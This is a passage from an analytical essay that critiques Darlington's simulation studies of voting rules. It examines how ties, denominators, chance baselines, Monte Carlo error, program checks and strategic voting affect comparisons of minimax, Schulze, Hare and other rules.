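A sign test shows whether luck could explain shares this close to 50%. If two rules are equally good, each trial that only one of them gets right is like a coin toss. With *a* such trials for one rule and *b* for the other, the test calculates

$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

and luck alone takes *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time. Without the ties, *z* is 2.3 for the error study (p = 0.02), 0.6 for sampling (p = 0.55) and 1.2 for centrism (p = 0.21). With ties counted as failures, it was 43 in the error study. Pooling all three studies gives 4,062 to 3,837, or a *z* of 2.5. So minimax-T2 probably does find the target more often than Schulze, but its lead is 225 trials in 300,000.

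In the 2016 counts, the trials in which Schulze tied were at most slightly harder than the others. Minimax-T2 succeeded in 34.9% of the error trials in which Schulze tied, compared with 34.3% of all error trials. The figures were 43.2% and 47.9% for sampling, and 50.6% and 53.3% for centrism. These counts give little support to Darlington's argument, in a later paper, that leaving out Schulze's ties favours Schulze by ignoring the trials hardest for it.

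Ties cost some other rules far more:

| Study | Rival | Minimax-T2's share, counting ties | Rival named a winner, only minimax-T2 right | Rival named a winner, only rival right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | SSMD | 96% | 226 | 350 |
| Error | SSSMD | 99% | 27 | 53 |
| Error | Copeland | 95% | 1,361 | 1,548 |
| Sampling | SSMD | 99% | 90 | 102 |
| Sampling | Copeland | 99% | 374 | 321 |
| Centrism | Copeland | 99% | 405 | 360 |

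In the error study, all three rules did better than minimax-T2 in the trials where they named a winner, and chance is unlikely to explain this (*z* is 5.2 for SSMD). Copeland still has a serious fault, because it tied in 83% of the paradoxes in the error study and 96% in the other two. But a tie-breaker could fix SSMD's ties as easily as it fixes minimax's.

Minimax needs its tie-breaker because the plain version often ties when there is a Condorcet paradox. In sets of 1,000 paradoxes with four candidates, it tied 386 times with 75 voters and 544 times with 35. For ten candidates, Darlington reports 10,487 ties in a million trials, "all displaying a Condorcet paradox", which would be a tie rate of only 1%. But the million probably counts every election, including those without a paradox. At his usual rate of one paradox in 38, about 26,000 of the elections would have been paradoxes, and minimax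 would have tied in about 40% of those.

If plain minimax had tied in 40% of the trials in the error study and those ties had counted as failures, its success rate would have dropped from 34% to about 21%, assuming it lost successes in proportion. That is well below Schulze's 31%, so the ranking of the two rules depends on which of them gets a tie-breaker.

Minimax-T2's tie-breaker does better than an arbitrary choice among the tied candidates. Darlington compared the two methods, and in the 5,486 cases where they picked different candidates, the tie-breaker picked the more central one 3,468 times (63%).

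Schulze has too few ties, which raises a further doubt. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 3. Under plain minimax, B and C tie with a worst loss of 1, and they also tie under Schulze and SSMD. When the Smith set has three members, if one of these three rules produces a tie, so do the other two, apart from rare cases involving a candidate outside the cycle. Yet in the sampling study SSMD tied in 34% of trials and Schulze in only 8%.

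Darlington's program must have broken many of Schulze's ties, unless most of the cycles had four or more members, which is unlikely with voters drawn from a normal distribution. A programming shortcut could have this effect: electing whoever wins the most chain comparisons, instead of finding every candidate whom nobody beats on chains of wins. In the five-voter election, the shortcut elects C, who beats A on chains, while B ties with both. Minimax-T2 also elects C. The shortcut might also explain the 2,175 trials of the one-ballot study in which only Schulze found the hidden winner. Such trials should be impossible if Schulze's ties count as failures.

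The 2016 studies don't treat ties consistently across rules either. They report no ties for Hare or Coombs, although with 75 voters and ten candidates, two candidates must often have tied for fewest first places or most last places. Plurality tied in 19% of trials in the error study but in none of the 100,000 trials in the centrism study. The program must have broken the unreported ties somehow, while Schulze's remaining ties counted as failures.

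#### Darlington's later checks

Darlington also tested whether minimax had won only because it had a tie-breaker. He generated three million elections with ten candidates and compared the rules in those where Schulze produced a single winner and minimax chose someone else. Minimax chose the better candidate in 743 and Schulze in 633, which is 54% for minimax (*z* = 3.0). Among the elections where minimax had needed its tie-breaker, minimax chose better in 700 and Schulze in 566. He concluded that no new tie-breaker could make Schulze outperform minimax.

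If both counts come from the same elections, as his description suggests, subtracting one from the other gives the cases in which neither rule needed a tie-breaker:

| Voters | Minimax needed its tie-breaker: minimax better, Schulze better | Neither needed one: minimax better, Schulze better |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 447, 364 | 20, 42 |
| 100 | 240, 196 | 19, 23 |
| 500 | 13, 6 | 4, 2 |
| All | 700, 566 | 43, 67 |

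Minimax's tie-breaker decided 92% of the disagreements, and Schulze won the others 67 to 43. The sample is small (*z* = 2.3), but it suggests that minimax's lead comes from its tie-breaker rather than its basic rule.

Darlington's conclusion about tie-breakers also goes too far. At the rates in his centrism study, Schulze would have tied in about 2,200 of the million elections with 75 voters, while minimax's lead was only 61. A Schulze tie-breaker slightly better than minimax's could have made up the difference.

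In a 2022 version of the same paper, Darlington left out every trial in which any of the rules tied, and defined the better winner as the one with the higher mean rating:

| Voters | Paradoxes | Minimax and Schulze disagreed | Minimax chose better | Minimax's share | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 3,965 | 2,021 | 51% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 46 | 25 | 54% | 0.6 |

He called minimax and Schulze "essentially tied" in quality and preferred minimax because it is simpler and produces fewer ties. Earlier versions had described minimax's margins over Schulze as "enormous", so he had changed his mind based on the evidence.

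#### A fair way to handle ties

How a simulation treats ties can change its ranking of the rules. In the 2018 study of 13 rules, a rule that tied counted as worse than its rival unless the rival had elected the least central candidate. A rule that tied the two best of ten candidates would therefore lose to one that elected the ninth best. Schulze came behind minimax, Black and Nanson in that study. When Darlington excluded ties, Schulze came closest to minimax of the eleven rivals he compared with it, ahead of Black and Nanson.

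The simplest fair method is to give every rule the same kind of tie-breaker. Schulze's own paper has a section on tie-breaking, although Darlington wrote that he knew of no tie-breaker for Schulze's rule. According to *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024), Schulze suggests drawing a ballot at random and ranking the tied candidates in its order. If A and C are tied and the drawn ballot ranks the candidates B, C, A, C wins.

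*Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* proposes another method that would work for any rule based on margins:

1. Put the head-to-head races in random order.
2. Add 1/*m*² to the margin of the first race, 2/*m*² to the second and so on, where *m* is the number of candidates.
3. Apply the rule to the adjusted margins.

With ten candidates there are 45 races, so the additions run from 0.01 to 0.45. They are too small to change the order of two unequal margins, but they separate all the equal ones. A simulation could use the same adjusted margins for minimax, Schulze and ranked pairs, and none of the three rules would then produce a tie.

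A program can also give partial credit for ties. If a rule ties three candidates and the target is one of them, the rule scores a third of a hit, which is its expected score if the tied candidates draw lots. If the target isn't among them, the rule scores nothing. To score ties this way, the program must record which candidates tied, which Darlington's program didn't do.

### Denominators

Minimax-T2's advantage over Schulze in the centrism study looks enormous or negligible depending on which trials are in the denominator:

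| Trials in the denominator | Minimax-T2 | Schulze |
|---|---|---|
| Paradoxes that only one rule got right | 82% | 18% |
| The same, without Schulze's ties | 51% | 49% |
| All paradoxes | 53.3% | 49.1% |

Since only one election in 38 is a paradox in this model, a lead of 4.2 points among paradoxes is a lead of 0.11 points among all elections. Minimax-T2 would find the most central candidate in about one more election in every 900. Without the ties, the gain would be about one election in 62,000.

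A large denominator makes two rules look more alike when their agreement is given as a percentage. Darlington's figure of 99.994% agreement between CMO and minimax covers 9.1 million elections, nearly all of which had a Condorcet winner. The two rules disagreed in 546 of the 50,000 elections without one, so their agreement there was 98.9%, which is still high. But a rule that elected the Condorcet winner when there was one and otherwise drew lots would agree with CMO in 99.6% of all elections, so an overall figure above 99% means little by itself.

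The choice between paradoxes and all elections matters most for rules that aren't Condorcet-consistent. In the 2016 error and sampling studies, which used only paradoxes, minimax-T2 won 56% and 61% of the one-sided trials against Coombs, and 66% and 75% against Hare. In the centrism study, which used all elections, it won 76% against Coombs and 94% against Hare. The target was different too, but Darlington's 2022 studies used one target for both kinds of election. The table shows how often the Condorcet winner, or the minimax winner in a paradox, had a higher mean rating than the rival's winner when the two differed:

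| Rival | Elections with a Condorcet winner, 100 voters | The same, 1,000 voters | Paradoxes, 100 voters | Paradoxes, 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 69.9% | 87.0% | 53.8% | 62.3% |
| Coombs | 80.0% | 91.9% | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| Approval | 88.4% | 95.2% | 69.3% | 69.9% |
| Hare | 95.6% | 98.0% | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| Plurality | 97.3% | 98.9% | 85.8% | 83.4% |

(Darlington lists Borda and Hare in the paradox columns as Black and Condorcet-Hare, which are the same thing there.)

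Every rival rule looks better in paradoxes, where no candidate beats all the others. Hare, for example, has less chance there to make its worst mistake, which is to eliminate a centrist whom most voters would accept. Results from elections with a Condorcet winner matter far more to a town choosing between Hare and minimax, because nearly all its elections will have one. Only paradoxes help in choosing between minimax and Schulze, but a study should also report how rare they are.

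Excluding ties can make the denominator depend on which rules are in the study. In the 2022 studies, a tie under any one rule removed the trial for all of them, so adding another rule that often ties could change the results for minimax and Schulze. Including Copeland would have removed nearly every trial with a paradox. Darlington left it out, but doesn't say how many trials the other rules removed.

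He is open about choosing a design that enlarges the differences between rules, and lists five features that do so:

- Each election has ten candidates, more than in many studies.
- A rule beats another by electing a better candidate, even if neither elects the best one.
- The percentages are shares of the elections in which the two rules disagree.
- Elections with and without a Condorcet winner are separate.
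- Three of the four studies have 100,000 trials.

These are sensible ways to detect a difference, and he suggests they may explain why his differences are larger than those in many other studies. But someone choosing a rule also needs to know how often two rules disagree and how much worse the losing candidate is. In his percentages, a win by 0.001 rating points counts as much as a win by a whole point.

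### Chance

In Darlington's three ten-candidate studies of 2016, approval voting succeeded about 10% of the time, no better than chance. It found the target 9,985, 10,114 and 10,004 times in 100,000 trials per study, while random picks would average 10,000 with a standard error of 95.

The cross-tabulation makes this look even more like guessing:

| Study | Rule | Success rate when minimax-T2 was right | Success rate when minimax-T2 was wrong |
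|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Approval | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Sampling | Approval | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Centrism | Approval | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Centrism | Plurality | 31.5% | 15.2% |

Any rule that uses the voters' opinions should do better in elections that are easy for minimax-T2, as plurality does, but approval voting's success was unrelated to minimax-T2's.

Approval voting also tied too rarely. Approval totals are whole numbers, and 75 voters approving three candidates each on average would often produce a tie for first place, even if they approved at random. But approval tied in only 59 of the 100,000 error trials, while plurality tied in 18,952. The most likely explanation is a programming error that kept the approval totals from deciding the winner, though confirming this would require checking the program.

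The same thing happened in the moving-voters experiment, where approval had 10,005 hits and disagreed with minimax in 90,012 of 100,000 trials. With the three-quarters cutoff in the 2022 studies, approval elected the Condorcet winner in about 65% of elections that had one, so there is no reason to believe the earlier scores. Darlington attributed them to how little information approval ballots carry, but plurality ballots carry even less and scored well above chance.

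In the four-candidate error study, minimax-T2 found the hidden winner in 29% of trials, close to the 25% expected from drawing lots. The 29% assumes 100,000 trials. If there were actually 121,231, the total of the study's nine counts, the rate was 24%. Either way, the study provides little evidence about which rule is better at finding a hidden winner, because the errors had hidden the winner almost completely.

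That may be a side effect of the design. If the program kept adding error to each election until a paradox appeared, it would have had to add more with four candidates than with ten, because paradoxes are rarer with four.

Success rates for different numbers of candidates are easier to compare after subtracting the share due to chance. If *h* is the hit rate and *m* is the number of candidates, the corrected rate is

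$$\frac{h - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect rule. Minimax-T2's 34% with ten candidates becomes 27%, and its 29% with four becomes 6%.

The easiest way to apply this benchmark is to add an eleventh rule that picks a candidate at random. Paradox trials should also include a second random rule that picks only from the Smith set and is harder to beat. A rule that does no better than this second one is only identifying the candidates in the cycle, not choosing well among them.

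### Monte Carlo error

A simulation with different random numbers would give slightly different results, and the standard deviation of those results is the Monte Carlo error. For a success rate *p* over *R* trials, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{R}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{p(1-p)}{SE^2}$$

*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) calculates how many trials are needed to estimate a rate with a standard error of half a percentage point. A rate of 95% needs 95 × 5 / 0.5², or 1,900 trials, and a rate of 50%, the worst case, needs 10,000. The paper also reviewed published simulation studies and found that only four of the 87 that stated their number of repetitions gave any reason for it.

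If the formula for the error is too complicated to use, a pilot run can estimate the variance. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) ran 100 simulations under each condition and used the largest variance to calculate that it needed 2,000. The R package *SimEngine* (2024) can automatically report Monte Carlo errors with its results.

Comparing two rules on the same elections needs far fewer trials than comparing them on separate ones. In the error study without Schulze's ties, minimax-T2 had 136 more hits than Schulze out of 100,000 trials, a lead of 0.14 points. Only the 3,376 trials that one rule got right and the other got wrong contribute to the standard error of that lead, so the standard error is √3,376 / 100,000, or 0.06 points. If each rule had faced its own 100,000 elections, the standard error would have been about 0.21 points, too large to distinguish the lead from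 chance.

So the number that matters is how many trials the two rules split. If one rule's true share of them is 50% + *δ*, a study needs about

$$D = \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}$$

of them for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. (The 1.96 is a coincidence. It is the square of half the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the usual cutoffs for significance and power.)

| Better rule's true share | Split trials needed |
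|---|---|
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Darlington's study with 1,000 voters had 46 such trials. A sample that small can reliably detect a difference between the rules only if one rule's true share is about 70% or more, so 25 out of 46 is consistent with equality or with a moderate advantage for either rule. The study does show that minimax and Schulze rarely disagree in large electorates, because that conclusion rests on all 10,000 paradoxes.

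Detecting a 51% share takes many simulated elections when paradoxes are rare. In the centrism study, minimax-T2 and Schulze split 2.4% of the paradoxes, not counting ties. Getting 19,600 split trials would take about 820,000 paradoxes, and so about 31 million elections. A modern computer can run that many, but an advantage this small would affect so few elections that detecting it has little practical value.

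One way to control the error is to run the program until it has found a fixed number of disagreements. Darlington compared minimax with Condorcet-Hare this way, stopping at 1,000 disagreements under each set of conditions, so every percentage in that study has an error of at most 1.6 points.

Before seeing any results, a researcher should decide when to stop simulating. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a preregistered simulation study of medical prediction models, fixed its numbers of repetitions in advance and redrew none, even when a simulated dataset contained no cases of the outcome. A researcher studying paradoxes has to discard most of the generated elections, but can state the rule for discarding them in advance and report how many were discarded.

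Darlington says he was agnostic when he began his simulations and redesigned them to focus on minimax after it kept winning. He had guessed in early 2015 that Coombs was the best rule, so he wasn't trying to confirm an existing preference for minimax. But redesigning a study around the leading rule gives that rule advantages its rivals lack, and minimax got its tie-breaker this way. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* warns that the freedom to redesign a study can make any method look superior.

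### Checking the program

Monte Carlo error shrinks as the number of trials grows, but a programming mistake doesn't. A few small elections with known winners will catch many mistakes:

| Ballots | Correct result |
|---|---|
| 5 B, D, A, C; 4 C, A, B, D; 1 A, C, B, D; 1 A, C, D, B | Plurality and Borda elect B, Hare elects C, and every Condorcet-consistent rule elects A |
| 1 A, B, C; 2 B, C, A; 2 C, A, B | Plain minimax and Schulze tie B and C; minimax-T2 elects C |
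| The park village, where D loses each race by one vote | Minimax elects D; Schulze ties A and B |

The second election would show whether a Schulze program uses the shortcut described above.

Other checks use random elections and need no known winner:

- If every voter approves only their favourite, approval and plurality must elect the same candidate. This might have caught the fault in Darlington's approval results.
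- With three candidates, minimax, Schulze and Kemeny must always agree unless there is a tie.
- Shuffling the order in which the program stores the candidates should not change any rule's success rate. If it does, the program is probably breaking ties in favour of whoever comes first on the list.
- Every row of counts must add up to the number of trials.

Darlington's moving-voters table contains a mistake. The hits, misses and ties add up to 99,982 for SSMD and 100,018 for SSSMD. Swapping the two tie counts makes both rows add up to 100,000. This mistake is harmless, unlike the wrong totals in the four-candidate Kemeny studies.

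The fourth version of Darlington's paper reported a small comparison of minimax with Condorcet-Hare. He later discovered a programming error in it, disclosed the error, and replaced the study with a larger one. The new study covered 32 combinations of 3, 5, 10 or 15 candidates, 15, 35, 75 or 155 voters, and two or three issues. Of the 1,000 disagreements between the two rules in each combination, minimax chose the better winner in 561 to 876, and in 763 on average. Even the lowest figure is nearly four standard errors above the 500 expected by chance.

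Varying the settings like this shows whether a result depends on them, which a single run with 75 voters and ten candidates can't do. Varying the source of the voters is useful for the same reason. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* surveyed 163 papers from three artificial-intelligence conferences, 130 of which used ranked ballots. About 16% of those 130 relied on impartial culture alone. The guide recommends using several sources of data, and prefsampling, a Python package by the same researchers, generates elections from the most popular models.

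Publishing the program lets other people find mistakes its author missed. Darlington's program would show how large his rating errors were, what his approval voters approved and how he chose his Schulze winners, which his written descriptions leave unclear. The random seed should be published too. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* also advises recording the state of the random-number generator at the end of a run, so that a later run can add new trials without repeating the old ones.

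## What published comparisons found and why they disagree

Darlington simulated elections with ten candidates, two issues and honest voters. Other researchers have made different choices, and their studies don't rank the rules in the same order.

Tideman and Plassmann tested 14 rules in their spatial model of real elections. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) tests 54 rules on three-candidate elections from six sources. Two are surveys in which people rate politicians, the German Politbarometer and the American National Election Studies (ANES). The other four are a spatial model with one issue, a spatial model with eight issues, impartial culture, and impartial anonymous culture.

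*A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* (Zhang, Killewald and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research firm Mathematica, models voters on ANES data and simulates more than half a million US Senate elections. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* bases its electorates on the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of over 50,000 Americans.

| Study | Voters and candidates | Rules | Target | Leading result |
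|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Plassmann | Spatial model imitating real votes | 14 | Best candidate in the model | Black first; Bucklin, plurality and anti-plurality last |
| Green-Armytage and colleagues | Six sources, three candidates | 54 | Highest total utility | Most rules nearly equal, plurality behind |
| Darlington | Normal, two issues, ten candidates, 100 or 1,000 voters | 12 | Highest mean rating | Condorcet-consistent rules far ahead |
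| Zhang and colleagues | ANES data | 8 | Winners who are centrist, representative and preferred by majorities; few spoilers | Condorcet-consistent rules far ahead; plurality and Hare last |
| *Candidate Moderation* | Survey data, one issue, 100,001 voters, three or four candidates | 5 | Closeness to the median voter | Condorcet's lead over Hare mostly disappears with realistic ballots |

(Anti-plurality elects the candidate with the fewest last places.)

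### Results that recur

Plurality finished at or near the bottom in all five studies. The main exception is Delaware in one setup of *Candidate Moderation*, where plurality's winners were the closest to the median voter.

The Condorcet-consistent rules also hardly differed from one another. Zhang and colleagues found minimal differences among them. On the German survey data, every such rule that Green-Armytage and colleagues tested elected the candidate with the highest total utility in 95.1% to 95.4% of elections. Minimax and Schulze rarely disagreed in Darlington's larger electorates. Darlington and Tideman found that minimax and ranked pairs disagreed in only 16 of a million elections with six candidates and 1,001 voters, and minimax chose the better candidate in 13 of those.

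A third recurring result is that polarised electorates separate the rules most. In *Candidate Moderation*, the gap between Hare and Condorcet methods is largest in states whose voters are spread widely around a central average. The polarised electorate also separates the rules most among the eight in *Electoral Systems Simulator*, whose target is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the voters. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* measures how often Hare elects the weakest of three candidates, under four definitions of "weakest". The rate is at most 5% in most models, but over 20% in some spatial models when "weakest" means lowest total utility. Rates that high occur only with extreme polarisation.

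The studies disagree most about Hare. Zhang and colleagues put it at the bottom with plurality on every measure. But the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *New Report and Interactive Website* (2025) puts it at the top with Condorcet methods. That report summarises a study of about 4,000 real ranked elections and millions of simulated ones.

### All elections or only the disagreements

Some of the conflict comes from how results are counted. Darlington's percentages are shares of the elections in which two rules produce different winners. The last column below uses his counts to give the share of all elections in which the rule elected someone worse than the Condorcet winner. All 100,000 elections had 1,000 voters and a Condorcet winner.

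| Rule | Elected someone else | Condorcet winner better, as a share of those | Rule elected someone worse, as a share of all elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 14.5% | 87.0% | 12.6% |
| STAR | 18.6% | 90.2% | 16.8% |
| Coombs | 8.5% | 91.9% | 7.8% |
| Bucklin | 24.9% | 93.1% | 23.1% |
| Majority judgment | 10.8% | 83.1% | 9.0% |
| Approval | 34.0% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Hare | 48.5% | 98.0% | 47.5% |
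| Plurality with runoff | 51.5% | 98.3% | 50.6% |
| Plurality | 69.6% | 98.9% | 68.8% |

Darlington ranks Borda above Coombs because Borda does better when it departs from the Condorcet winner. But Coombs departs much less often, so it elects a worse candidate in 7.8% of all elections, compared with 12.6% for Borda. This overall rate would matter more to a town choosing between the two rules.

Darlington writes that the Condorcet winner was better in at least 87% of disagreements with each of the nine rules, but his figure for majority judgment is 83.1%. That lower figure is believable. Majority judgment failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 26.7% of elections with 100 voters but only 10.8% with 1,000, while no other rule's rate changed by more than 3.4 points. When voters form a round cloud, the median distance to a candidate grows with the candidate's distance from the centre. Majority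 judgment therefore errs there only because of chance variation in who votes, which matters less as the electorate grows. Hare errs by eliminating centrists, which adding voters doesn't prevent.

The same difference in counting explains why Darlington and Green-Armytage et al. formed opposite impressions of Condorcet-Hare. Minimax and Condorcet-Hare disagreed in 73% of Darlington's paradoxes with 100 voters, and minimax chose the better candidate in 80% of those cases. If only one election in 38 is a paradox, as in his ten-candidate trials with 75 voters, minimax comes out ahead in a net 1.1% of all elections. On the German survey data, which had three candidates, minimax found the candidate with the highest total utility in 95.19% of elections and Condorcet-Hare in 95.16%.

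### Why Black or Borda sometimes comes first

Tideman and Plassmann found that Black's rule did best of the 14 rules they compared, especially with few voters. In Darlington's simulated Condorcet paradoxes, minimax beat Black's rule by 54 to 46 with 100 voters and by 62 to 38 with 1,000. The two studies favor different rules, but in both, Black's rule does relatively better in small electorates.

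Ties, which Darlington excluded from these studies, may account for part of the remaining difference. A companion study, *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* (Plassmann and Tideman, 2014), found that most ties and anomalies occur less often under Black and Nanson than under the other rules, especially with few voters. Plain minimax often ties in small electorates, and a study that breaks those ties arbitrarily would favor Black.

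How well Borda does against other rules depends on the number of issues. In five of Green-Armytage and colleagues' six sources, a rule that, like Borda, gives points for each place on the ballot was the most efficient ranked-ballot rule, though it tied for first on the ANES data. In the one-issue spatial model, every such rule did worse than every Condorcet-consistent rule.

Green-Armytage and colleagues think the one-issue model is unrealistic. On a line, only the two outermost candidates can be anyone's last choice, which doesn't match real ballots. Across the 54 rules, efficiency scores from the German surveys correlate at 0.99 with those from the eight-issue model, but at only 0.59 with those from the one-issue model. This is also a reason for caution about *Candidate Moderation*, which uses a single line.

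### Strategic voting

Almost all the results so far assume that voters rank the candidates honestly. Strategic voting is the largest thing the simulations leave out, because it can create a paradox where honest ballots have a Condorcet winner, and Condorcet-consistent rules can elect different candidates only when there is a paradox.

Darlington gives an example with 15 voters:

| Voters | Honest ranking | Ranking after the plot |
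|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 5 | B, A, C | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A | C, B, A |

When everyone votes honestly, A is the Condorcet winner, beating B 8–7 and C 11–4. The five voters in the second row then "bury" A, which means ranking a strong rival last to stop them from winning. Now A loses to C by 3, C loses to B by 7, and B loses to A by 1, so minimax elects B and their strategy works.

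In this example, burying fails under Condorcet-Hare. It doesn't change anyone's first choice, so the count still starts with 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. Hare eliminates C, and A then beats B 8–7.

#### Efficiency against resistance

Green-Armytage and colleagues measured how often voters could change an election's result by voting strategically. They call a result manipulable if the voters who prefer some other candidate to the honest winner could elect that candidate by changing their own ballots in any way, while everyone else votes honestly. A rule's resistance is the share of elections in which its result is not manipulable, and its efficiency is the share in which honest votes elect the candidate with the highest total utility.

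The German data came from 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008, with a median of 1,012 respondents per survey. Treating every set of three politicians in a survey as an election gave 126,637 elections.

| Rule | Resistance | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator (one ballot drawn by lot decides) | 100% | 51.8% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Hare | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Minimax | 84.6% | 95.2% |
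| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Black | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| Approval | 71.9% | 95.4% |
| Coombs | 65.7% | 94.9% |
| Borda | 62.3% | 95.4% |
| Range | 18.1% | 100% |

Condorcet-Hare is 43 points more efficient than the random dictator and only 2 points less resistant to manipulation. Further gains in efficiency require much larger losses of resistance. Minimax is 0.03 points more efficient than Condorcet-Hare but 13 points less resistant, so voters could manipulate minimax in about 15% of elections and Condorcet-Hare in 2%. Green-Armytage and colleagues therefore prefer Condorcet-Hare unless it is safe to assume that voters are honest, as when friends choose a restaurant. In that case, range voting might be best.

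They also proved that making Hare elect any Condorcet winner can't open it to new manipulation. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose A wins under Hare and no group can get a result it prefers.
2. Then no majority prefers another candidate, B, to A. A majority can always elect B under Hare by ranking B first, so it would have done so.
3. Nobody except A can therefore be the Condorcet winner, and A also wins under Condorcet-Hare.
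4. The voters who prefer B to A already rank B above A, and there are too few of them. Nothing they do can make B beat A head to head, so B can't become the Condorcet winner.
5. They can't elect B through the Hare count either, by the first step.

The same proof works for plurality, Borda, approval, range and any other rule that lets a majority elect whomever it likes if it knows the other ballots. Modifying range to elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists raises its resistance from 18% to 71%.

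Resistance measures only whether a plot could succeed, not how often voters would try one, how much harm it would do, or what would happen if their opponents plotted too. Darlington warns about rival plots, and his 15-voter example shows the danger. If the six A supporters bury B while the five B supporters bury A, C beats A 9–6 and B 10–5. Every Condorcet-consistent rule, including Condorcet-Hare, then elects C, although 11 of the 15 voters honestly rank C last. Plain Hare still elects A, so it is safer than Condorcet-Hare here, even though the two have equal resistance when only one group plots.

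#### Darlington's burying simulation

Darlington agrees that Condorcet-Hare resists strategy better than minimax, but argues that voters have little reason to vote strategically under either rule. He generated 100,000 elections with five candidates and 1,000 voters. In each election, candidate A was the Condorcet winner under honest voting, and the main challenger, B, would have been the Condorcet winner if A had not run. He then had every voter who preferred B to A rank A last.

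| Winner after the burying | Minimax | Condorcet-Hare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34.1% | 60.5% |
| B | 32.7% | 15.7% |
| Someone else | 33.1% | 23.8% |

(Darlington's four counts for A's fate under the two rules add up to 99,982. They match his other totals if one of them, 3,823, is a misprint for 3,841, and the table assumes that it is.)

Under minimax, the plot led to a win for someone else slightly more often than for B. The plotters' average rating of the winner rose in only 49.7% of the elections that A lost. Darlington concludes that plotting isn't worthwhile, that few voters will bother, and that society should therefore choose the rule that works best with honest votes.

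The simulation supports this only for plotters who know nothing about how others will vote. B's supporters buried A in every election, whether or not it was likely to work. A campaign with decent polls would try it only when B was strong against the remaining candidates, and would succeed more often. Green-Armytage and colleagues instead assume that plotters know everyone else's ballots. Real campaigns are somewhere in between, so the true risk under minimax probably is too. Darlington also counts how often the plotters gained and lost, but not by how much.

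His results also weaken his conclusion. With honest votes, minimax and Condorcet-Hare would have agreed in all 100,000 elections, because every election had a Condorcet winner. After the burying, A won under one rule but not the other in 34% of them. If strategic voting is common, it will affect the choice between the two rules far more than honest paradoxes do. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government says research on Condorcet voting hasn't yet shown how serious a threat strategic voting is in practice.

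### From simulated elections to real ones

The best check on a simulation is how often its rules disagree compared with the same rules on real ballots. For Hare and Condorcet methods, the gap is large:

| Elections | Hare and Condorcet methods elect different people |
|---|---|
| Darlington, ten candidates, 1,000 voters | 48.5% |
| *Candidate Moderation*, four candidates, one version of Michigan | About 35% |
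| Calia and Sivek, six candidates, two issues, 10,000 voters | 16% |
| Flanigan and Volić's database of about 3,000 real elections | Under 1% |

Simulations usually treat all candidates as equally serious and draw their positions from the same distribution. Real elections often have one or two strong candidates and several weak ones, and every reasonable rule then picks the same winner. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy likewise found that Hare and Condorcet methods agree in the overwhelming majority of real elections, and concluded that the choice between them would make little practical difference.

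Paradoxes are also rare in real data, occurring in about 1% of the Scottish council elections and one of 253 national surveys, so Darlington's studies of paradoxes are mostly relevant to small groups. But the voting rule used in a real election may have influenced who ran. Green-Armytage and colleagues note that Hare is more likely than Condorcet-Hare to give losing candidates a reason to withdraw. When there is a Condorcet winner, removing a losing candidate can change the result under Hare but not under Condorcet-Hare. Withdrawals may therefore have kept some contests in which Hare would have failed out of the ballot data.

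#### Short ballots

Many real voters rank only one or two candidates. *Candidate Moderation* tests what this does. In its basic model, every voter knows where the candidates stand and ranks all of them. In the "ideological truncation" model, a voter leaves out any candidate more than a set distance away, and the researchers chose that distance so that about a third of voters would rank only one candidate, as in American elections. The "most realistic" model adds abstention and misjudged positions. These are the average distances between the winner and the median voter, in four-candidate elections with a polarised electorate:

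| Model | Condorcet method | Hare | Hare's extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, accurate ballots | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Ideological truncation | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
| Most realistic | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

Truncation closes the gap between Hare and the Condorcet method by making the Condorcet method worse, while barely changing Hare. Suppose a voter is at −0.5 and the candidates are at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the voter ranks only the first, the ballot doesn't record their preference for the centrist at 0.2 over the candidate at 0.4. The centrist loses many such votes in that comparison and may no longer be the Condorcet winner on the ballots.

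More than 99% of these elections still have a Condorcet winner, but because of short ballots it is often not the honest winner. Tests that keep only elections without a Condorcet winner, like Darlington's hidden-winner tests, would exclude these cases. No Condorcet-consistent rule can correct the result, because all such rules must elect the new Condorcet winner.

In the most realistic version of these elections, covering the 50 states and the District of Columbia, Bucklin's winners were closest to the median voter in 29 places, Borda's in 21 and Hare's in one. Among these five comparisons, only *Candidate Moderation* finds Bucklin beating Condorcet methods. Tideman and Plassmann put Bucklin among their three worst rules, and in Darlington's comparison it elected a worse candidate than the Condorcet winner in 23% of elections. The *Candidate Moderation* result depends on short ballots and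 a single left–right line, so it needs confirming in a model with more issues.

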